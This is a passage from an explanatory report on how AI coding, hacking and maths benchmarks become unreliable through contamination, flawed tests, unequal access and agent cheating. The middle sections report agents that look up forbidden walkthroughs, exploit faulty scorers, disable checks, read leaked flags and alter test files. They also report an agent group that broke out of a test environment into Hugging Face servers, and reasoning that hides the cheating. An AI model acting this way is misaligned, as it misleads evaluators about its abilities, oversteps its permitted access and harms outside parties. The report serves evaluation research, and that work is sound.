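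OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One came from an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
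- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had dealt with three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

OpenAI had picked these tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500. A model that wrote only correct fixes and never guessed an unstated requirement would therefore score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

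OpenAI's other reason was contamination, and the flawed tests made it matter more. A model trained on the original fix can supply the function name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to the project adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

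To look for contamination more systematically, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question other models. GPT-5 received the description, official fix and tests for each task. It then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to output what they had memorized about the task, and it could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task they revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have disclosed them, a second judge checked the conversations that appeared to show strong contamination. OpenAI's staff then read the examples the company published.

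All three models could recite parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix when given only the task's ID number. This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the answers. It is much weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a comparison in which models reproduced SWE-bench's official fixes far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark, which rules out one innocent explanation, general familiarity with public code.

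The remedies from the PetFinder case do little to stop a language model from using a fix it memorised in training. A reviewer can read a suspicious function in a contestant's program, but can't read a memorised fix that is spread across a model's billions of numbers. Cutting off the internet stops an AI agent from looking up the fix during the test, but doesn't remove what the model memorised. A ban on outside data would rule out language models altogether, because they are trained on it.

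OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks also come from public code. OpenAI's probes had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that AI companies were by then adding footnotes about memorisation to their own results, and criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task in either audit.

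*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The best system now solves 99.4 per cent of the remaining tasks, with no internet access except the connection to the model. The repairs make the grading fairer, but the original fixes are still public, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the work a model did from memory.

### Test items that do not exist yet

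One way to avoid contamination is to write new tasks and keep them secret, which OpenAI now favours. ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, has 100 tasks, 76 of them secret. But then everyone has to trust the people who keep the secret. Another way, which *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) proposes, is to keep adding recent tasks and test each model only on tasks newer than its training data. Outsiders then have to rely on the developer's word about when the model's training data end.

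The strongest remedy, which needs neither kind of trust, is for the organiser to collect the test items only after participants have handed in their finished programs. Because the answers do not exist before then, nobody can scrape, memorise or leak them, or use them to tune settings. The 2013 contest report recommended a weaker version, in which the organisers have the test set from the start but release it only after all models are frozen.

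Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, built a contest on this principle. The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, ran on Kaggle and, like SWE-bench, took its tasks from real problem reports on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Konwinski wanted to measure "how AI coders perform when they can't cheat", and offered a million dollars for the first open-source AI to score above 90 per cent.

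The first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. On 12 March, Konwinski (2025) wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that his team would begin collecting the test set. He promised to announce the first winners on 11 June and said that work on the next phase had already begun. Brandom (2025) reported in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* that the result came on 23 July. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, a prompt engineer from Brazil, won $50,000 for solving 7.5 per cent of the tasks. Konwinski expected further rounds every few months and thought participants would adapt over time.

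At about the same time, the best models were scoring around 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. These two figures are not enough to show that contamination caused the whole difference, because the K Prize was aimed at smaller, open models, while the best scores on SWE-bench Verified came from the largest commercial ones. The K Prize tasks may also have been harder, or more of them may have been broken. Konwinski said that it would take more rounds to get a better sense of what the scores meant. To isolate the effect of contamination, someone would have to run the same program on old and new tasks of equal difficulty.

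### The price of waiting

More than four months passed between the K Prize deadline and the announcement of a winner, and by then the programs were already out of date. The wait would be longer in other contests. In the liver contest from the first section, the hospital would need about 300 new scans, each read by radiologists, to find another 30 tumours.

Participants can also lose interest. According to a competitor's account in the AI Incident Database, the organisers of a Kaggle contest on identifying fish in photographs released most of the test images a week before the deadline. Only about 300 of some 2,300 competitors submitted anything in this second stage. Having competitors submit their software avoids the problem, because the organiser already has the programs and can run them without the competitors' help.

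A short collection period also yields few test items. If a round produces 120 usable tasks, a score of 7.5 per cent means nine solved tasks, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, so a rival with seven might be just as good. Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take nearly 700 tasks. An organiser could wait longer or accept tasks with less checking, but OpenAI's audits show how risky less checking is. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours just to sort out the tasks their automatic checks had flagged.

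A program that always wrote correct fixes would probably still miss the 90 per cent mark for the million-dollar prize if more than a tenth of the new tasks rejected correct fixes. In SWE-bench Verified, at least 16 per cent of tasks did so, even after expert screening.

Finally, the tasks change each round, and some rounds will be harder than others. If the winner solves 7.5 per cent in one round and 12 per cent in the next, the programs may have improved or the tasks may have been easier. The Kaggle staff accept that this makes rounds harder to compare. They argue that evaluators who have to choose should favour results that leaks can't distort over results that others can reproduce exactly, and should repeat the procedure with new tasks instead of reusing the same test. An organiser can recover part of the comparison by running the old winning program on the new tasks. If it still solves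 about 7.5 per cent, the tasks are probably about as hard as before.

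## CAISI's review of agent transcripts: when the tested system cheats

Test items collected after the deadline have no published answers, but an AI agent can still cheat on them. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files and often search the web. While trying to finish the task, the agent may find a flaw in the scoring program or an answer that someone left on the test machine.

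The Baidu engineers and the BestPetting team chose to break the rules, but an agent can break them during a test without its developer intending or knowing it. One likely reason is that developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including shortcuts. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, and CAISI's *Background* notes that models may have had chances to learn them before being tested.

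Agents leave a detailed record of their work, called a transcript. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a transcript as a log of the instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned.

### Published answers, faulty scorers and files out of bounds

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government. In December 2025 it published a review of its own old transcripts, in which Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". An agent can cheat without breaking a written rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong, because a score earned through a loophole misleads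 people either way.

OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5 looked up published walkthroughs for some of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. In each puzzle, the agent must find a secret string called a flag. Former competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of the puzzles.

Others exploited a faulty scorer. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to attack a server through one known weakness, but the scorer checks only the result, for instance whether the server has stopped responding. GPT-4o passed by overloading the server with data instead of using that weakness.

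Agents also found a Cybench flag that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. Hamin and Edelman class this as "solution contamination", the same category as looking up a walkthrough, and call exploiting a scorer "grader gaming". The location of the answer matters to an organiser because cutting off internet access doesn't stop an agent from reading a file on the test machine.

### Searching the old transcripts

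CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave each one to three language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the models also received the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known cheats for the benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful cheat it reported.

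Successful cheating was rare. Agents solved the task by cheating in 0.3 per cent of Cybench runs, three of them by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, whose published fixes also contaminate training data, agents looked up newer code in 0.1 per cent of runs and fooled the tests in 0.2 per cent. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, they cheated successfully in 4.8 per cent of runs. Hamin and Edelman call all of these figures lower bounds.

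Some of the cheating was concentrated in particular models or tasks. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once, and the only solutions that passed the tests by cheating were five from o4-mini, or 1 per cent of its attempts. In one of them, it disabled an internal check instead of fixing the bug that made the check fail. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

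CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded. Some agents altered test files on SWE-bench, but the scorer restores those files before grading. The low rates of successful cheating therefore reflect the design of the tests as well as the agents' behaviour.

### Twenty-two models and three sets of instructions

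The security company Dreadnode found far more cheating in July 2026. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. The agents could search the web, and each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions:

- The baseline instructions did not mention cheating.
- The standard instructions told the agent to solve the task legitimately and included the sentence "Do not search the internet for the flag or solution."
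- The severe instructions listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

The researchers audited all 1,518 resulting transcripts. They excluded 23 from the analysis because one model, Grok 4.20, gave up almost immediately on most tasks under the standard instructions.

| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes | Passes involving cheating | Clean passes, as a share of all runs |
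|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no tasks at all.

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores up to fivefold. In their most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks at baseline but only two of them cleanly. This probably overstates the inflation, because an agent that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean solutions to 20. Both changes are larger than the difference of roughly four tasks that the researchers expect by chance between two runs of the same model. Across all models, the baseline pass rate was 41.5 per cent, about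 5 points above the clean rate under the standard instructions. This 5-point gap is a better estimate of the inflation than the 15 points the paper gives.

Stricter instructions reduced forbidden web searches but not attempts to find answers on the test machine. Runs with a forbidden search fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the severe instructions, while runs in which the agent looked for answers on the machine rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs under the severe instructions, the agent mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

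### Why Dreadnode's rate is so much higher

CAISI's 0.3 per cent is a share of all runs, while Dreadnode's 37.1 per cent is a share of passes. As a share of baseline runs, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4 per cent (78 of 506), which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Dreadnode also counted cheating more broadly than CAISI, which included a run only if cheating had led to the solution. Dreadnode counted every successful run in which the agent had tried to cheat at any point, and a web search containing the original competition's name could be enough, even if it found nothing useful. The Meerkat study, an earlier audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, also calculated its rate as a share of successful runs but defined cheating more narrowly than Dreadnode. It found 16 cases among 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 per cent.

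The agents differed as well. Dreadnode gave its agents ready-made search tools, while CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools. CAISI's old transcripts covered models as old as Claude Sonnet 3.5, and only two of the newer models had successfully looked up a flag. Dreadnode's models were mostly from 2026.

Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already discourage cheating. This can't explain the difference from CAISI, because CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench instructions had not told agents to leave flags and walkthroughs alone. Nobody has reviewed both sets of transcripts in the same way, so we can't tell how much each of the other differences contributes.

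Whether a web search at baseline counts as cheating is debatable, since the agents had a search tool and no rule against using it. The answer doesn't matter for measuring hacking skill, because a downloaded flag is not evidence of skill. The 8.5 per cent figure under the severe instructions is a fairer measure of whether a model obeys rules.

### Which models cheat most

The security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's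 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the companies may not carry over to other tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found in July 2026 that all five models it examined sometimes attempted to cheat on hacking tasks with explicit rules. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and both Anthropic models had lower rates than all three from OpenAI. In Dreadnode's baseline the order was reversed, with Anthropic's models attempting to cheat in 44.2 per cent of runs and OpenAI's in 33.3 per cent. Under the severe instructions, Anthropic's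 models again had a slightly lower rate. GPT-5.4's rate ranged from 8.7 to 56.5 per cent in Dreadnode's tests, depending on the instructions.

A company choosing an agent should look for a test that resembles the work it wants done. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't easily check whether the rules in each scenario were clear.

### Cutting off the internet and removing the answers

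Cutting off the internet would have prevented most of the cheating Dreadnode saw, since 161 of the 167 baseline runs in which an agent tried to cheat involved a web search. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Without these resources, an agent might score lower than it would in real use.

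An offline agent can still exploit a faulty scorer or read an answer on its own machine. CAISI recommends deleting files and code histories that reveal solutions, preventing agents from changing anything the scorer relies on, and adding checks that agents don't know about. Dreadnode ran the target server separately from the agent and checked the flag from outside after the run.

The test environment also has to be secure enough to contain the agents. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. In a less serious case, AISI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, and the agent kept trying to reach AISI's evaluation systems until it triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have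 succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

### False alarms and incomplete transcripts

Reviewing transcripts can catch cheating that the barriers didn't prevent, but in hacking tests honest work often looks like cheating. Reading the flag file is the goal if the agent has broken into the target server, but it is cheating if the agent finds the file on its own machine. Dreadnode's keyword search could not reliably tell these apart, so a language model judged the context and a person decided the cases that remained unclear. CAISI's reviewers raised fewer false alarms once they had the intended solution, and fewer still after CAISI rewrote ambiguous rules. One old CVE-Bench rule forbade looking up any further information about the weakness, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code.

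Dreadnode's AI judge also overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111, so the researchers added the keyword search. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the 22 models under test and had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. The keyword search and the human checks limit any bias in its own favour, but Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy separately before using it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can register when an agent takes one, although this works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

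Reviewers can find only what the transcript records. AISI did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Even when it had a model's reasoning, the cheating was often not mentioned in it. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The log of commands and results is better evidence than a model's reasoning or its later account.

The organiser produces that log when participants submit software, but participants who submit runs produce it themselves and could leave out an embarrassing run. Outsiders often see no transcripts. SWE-bench publishes them, which let users check afterwards how much a loophole in the code histories had affected the leaderboard. Where the test items are secret, CAISI suggests publishing the transcripts for a representative part of the test.

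When agents work in teams, catching one cheat may not be enough to prevent others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents who could see a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34 per cent then cheated. An organiser who lets agents share their work should probably remove rejected solutions from the shared record.

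### Scores with and without cheating

Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to publish the share of clean passes, those achieved without cheating, next to the share of all passes. They found no mention of checking results for cheating in the reports of the four AI companies in their study that publish cybersecurity evaluations.

The way an evaluator counts runs with cheating can change the result enormously. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) when it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A contest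 organiser can also publish several figures, but has to base the ranking on one, and should announce which before seeing who benefits.

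## Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath: when some participants get more access

A contest can be unfair even if nobody breaks a rule. The organiser may allow some participants more attempts than others, or show one of them part of the test in advance. In 2025 critics raised these complaints about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by popular vote, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI.

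### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as an academic project and is now called Arena. A visitor to its website types a question or request, called a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each model *i* has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

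πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If model A has strength 3 and model B has strength 1, A should win 75 per cent of their battles. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models that have never been paired can still be compared through common opponents.

Arena converts the strengths into scores on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 10 points only 51.4 per cent. A visitor would hardly notice a 10-point difference, but it can decide which model ranks first.

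### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Arena's published data leave out private tests of unreleased models, so to find those tests the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

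"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google, and found none from academic labs. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes answer wrongly when asked who made them. They also cover the period just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when Meta may have been testing more than usual. A developer learned the score of each private variant and could publish only the best one.

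Llama 4 had already embarrassed Arena for a related reason. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an "experimental" version ranked second, but the version Meta released lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

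Developers also received different amounts of data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt visitors send to the model, but a developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20 per cent of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent.

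One cause of the inequality was that Arena showed some models more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34 per cent of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3 per cent. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80 per cent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 per cent of open ones. Because these shares are close, retirement explains less of the inequality than the total of 205 suggests.

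Old prompts help a developer prepare because some are submitted again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. Another language model then judged each copy against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, the one with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the one with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly.

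The paper describes the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 as a relative gain of 112 per cent. Arena objects that ArenaHard involves no human voters and does not represent the live leaderboard. That is a good reason not to apply the figure to Arena scores, but ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena's visitors, so some advantage on the live site is likely. Learning what users ask for is a legitimate way to improve a product, but the complaint is that a public project gave some companies far more of this information than it gave others.

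### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a company enters 27 variants, each with a true score of 1,200. Their measured scores differ by chance because each variant receives a limited number of votes. The standard error is the typical size of the gap between a measured score and the true score.

1. The probability that one variant's measured score is less than *x* standard errors above its true score is Φ(x), the bell-curve probability used earlier for the voting attack.
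2. The probability that all 27 stay below that level is Φ(x)²⁷.
3. This equals one half when x is about 1.95. Averaged over many repetitions, the highest of the 27 scores lies 2.0 standard errors above the true one.

The first few extra attempts bring most of the gain, which averages 0.56 standard errors for the better of two variants, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.25 for the best of 50.

To convert this into Arena points, take a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established scores. After *n* votes, its win rate has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Each percentage point corresponds to about 7 Arena points, so the score has a standard error of roughly 347/√n. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The company's best variant would therefore score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes per variant, or 13 after 3,000.

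Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other developers' models or variants ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap is statistical noise and that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer can benefit from noise by publishing only the higher score. With these margins, the better of two identical entries would on average score about 6 points above the model's true score.

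### The operators' reply

Arena's strongest objection is about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests many variants, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both results can't come from the same simulated family of models, since the best of 20 should beat the best of ten. Arena says the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 points for that case. Ties make scores less variable and would bring the result closer to Arena's, so 11 points is plausible for equally good variants.

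Real variants differ in quality, however. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the measurements have a standard error of σ. The best of 27 measured scores is on average 2√(τ² + σ²) above the family's mean. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. With τ = 20 and σ = 8, the winner scores on average 43 points above the mean, but its true score is only 37 points above it.

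New votes after release correct the 6 points of luck but not the other 37. Arena considers this a benefit because private testing helps developers find the model people like best, and it may well be one for someone choosing a chatbot. But a rival that tests only one variant can't pick the best of several, and could rank lower even if its models are better on average. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

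The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had favoured anyone. Arena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and let every developer test as many variants as its system could handle. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025 for Cohere, the company where most of the paper's authors worked. Singh and colleagues counted four Cohere variants by March, all entered for their study. The counts cover different periods, and Arena's includes image models. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, so developers who had read the existing policy may not have known that they could.

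Another disagreement is mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena says the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent when the correct figure is 40.9 per cent. The published paper's figure is 8.9 per cent, which covers only fully open-source models. Adding its open-weight models brings the share to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's number.

Both sides had something to gain. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses, and its researchers began asking questions in November 2024 because Arena seemed to show their model too rarely. Arena relies on developers for the models that attract visitors, and its team was turning the project into a company when the dispute began.

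### What changed on Arena by 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopt some of the researchers' five demands.

| Demand by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private scores confidentially and can withdraw an unreleased model |
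| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no fixed cap |
| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with exceptions |
| List every retired model | Public list of retired models |

The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the model again.

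Under Arena's 2026 rule, a score based on private testing is preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. In 2025 Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only for models from developers that had tested more than ten in parallel. The 2026 rule covers every privately tested model but sets no minimum number of votes. It also doesn't specify whether Arena discards the votes from private testing. If Arena combines 3,000 of those votes with 3,000 new ones, half of any boost the score got from luck in private testing remains.

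Outsiders still can't see how many variants a company tried. Arena could publish that number without revealing the names or scores of unreleased models, and readers could then estimate for themselves how trying multiple variants affected the results.

### FrontierMath's sponsor had the answers

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. The benchmark had hundreds of unpublished problems that could take a specialist hours or days to solve. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing them by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a record score of about 25 per cent for its model o3. On the same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support.

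The full arrangement became public in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

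The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI as the sponsor without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying, though Epoch AI could have told them earlier. Some might have refused to help a company improve its models.

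Epoch AI's staff said they had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not verify either statement. Even without training on the problems, a company that has the answers can score every version of a model and keep the best, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to test their models. This would be a milder form of what Baidu's team did with the ImageNet server.

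The holdout set was meant to settle such doubts, but it wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its record. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on "the holdout set we are developing".

By 2026 Epoch AI was publishing separate results for the two parts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and had not seen the other 20.

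| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% solved | 55% solved |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were held out, so OpenAI's models can solve such problems without having the answers.

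These results are weaker evidence that access made no difference at all. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from minus 5 to plus 25. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. A better check would compare the gap for OpenAI's models with that for competitors' models. If the held-out problems are harder, all the models should score lower on them, but if access helps, only OpenAI's should.

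### Errors in secret problems, and a new arrangement

Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to find mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were ultimately corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public. Publication alone might not have exposed the errors sooner, though, since SWE-bench Verified was entirely public and its faulty tests remained for well over a year.

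In 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. The FrontierMath page now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also does paid work for other developers. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* states that Epoch AI was paid for the evaluation and kept full editorial control.

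Epoch AI also changed the ownership of its next benchmark, launched in July 2026. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems no mathematician has solved. There are no solutions to leak, and a program called a verifier checks any proposed answer. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, although OpenAI was the only customer at launch. Buyers can test as many attempts as they like, but this is much less troubling than on an ordinary test, where a high score is useful only as evidence of ability. An answer to an unsolved problem may still be a mathematical discovery even if it passes after a thousand attempts.

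### Public rules and private questions

Outsiders can check a public test, but developers can train on it, and a secret test requires trust in the organiser. To address this, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues proposes that organisers keep a test's content private and renew it regularly, but publish its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works roughly this way. Its questions stay secret before the exam, but the College Board publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

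The paper supports the case for secrecy with economic models in which someone rewards performance on a test. If developers don't know exactly what will be tested, they have to spread their effort over everything the test might cover. The paper also presents the opposite view, that organisers should publish everything and keep adding new questions, because hidden content makes bias harder to detect and favours whoever has privileged access.

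FrontierMath shows why "private" is too vague a requirement. Its questions were private for everyone except the company that paid for them, and a published account of what the test measured would not have revealed that. Truong and colleagues warn about such conflicts of interest, giving the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on secret tests. Material resembling the test could end up in the training data that Scale AI's customers buy. An organiser would therefore also need to publish who has seen which questions and who is paying for the work.

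On Arena the questions were new every day and the scoring formula was public, yet some developers received more attempts and more data. Truong and colleagues conclude that organisers should treat the scoring formula and reporting rules as private content too. This would make it harder to tune a model to the formula, but it would also make unequal treatment harder to discover, because Singh and colleagues needed public rules and data to find it. Their main complaint was that too many scores were secret.

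### A sealed exam, published afterwards

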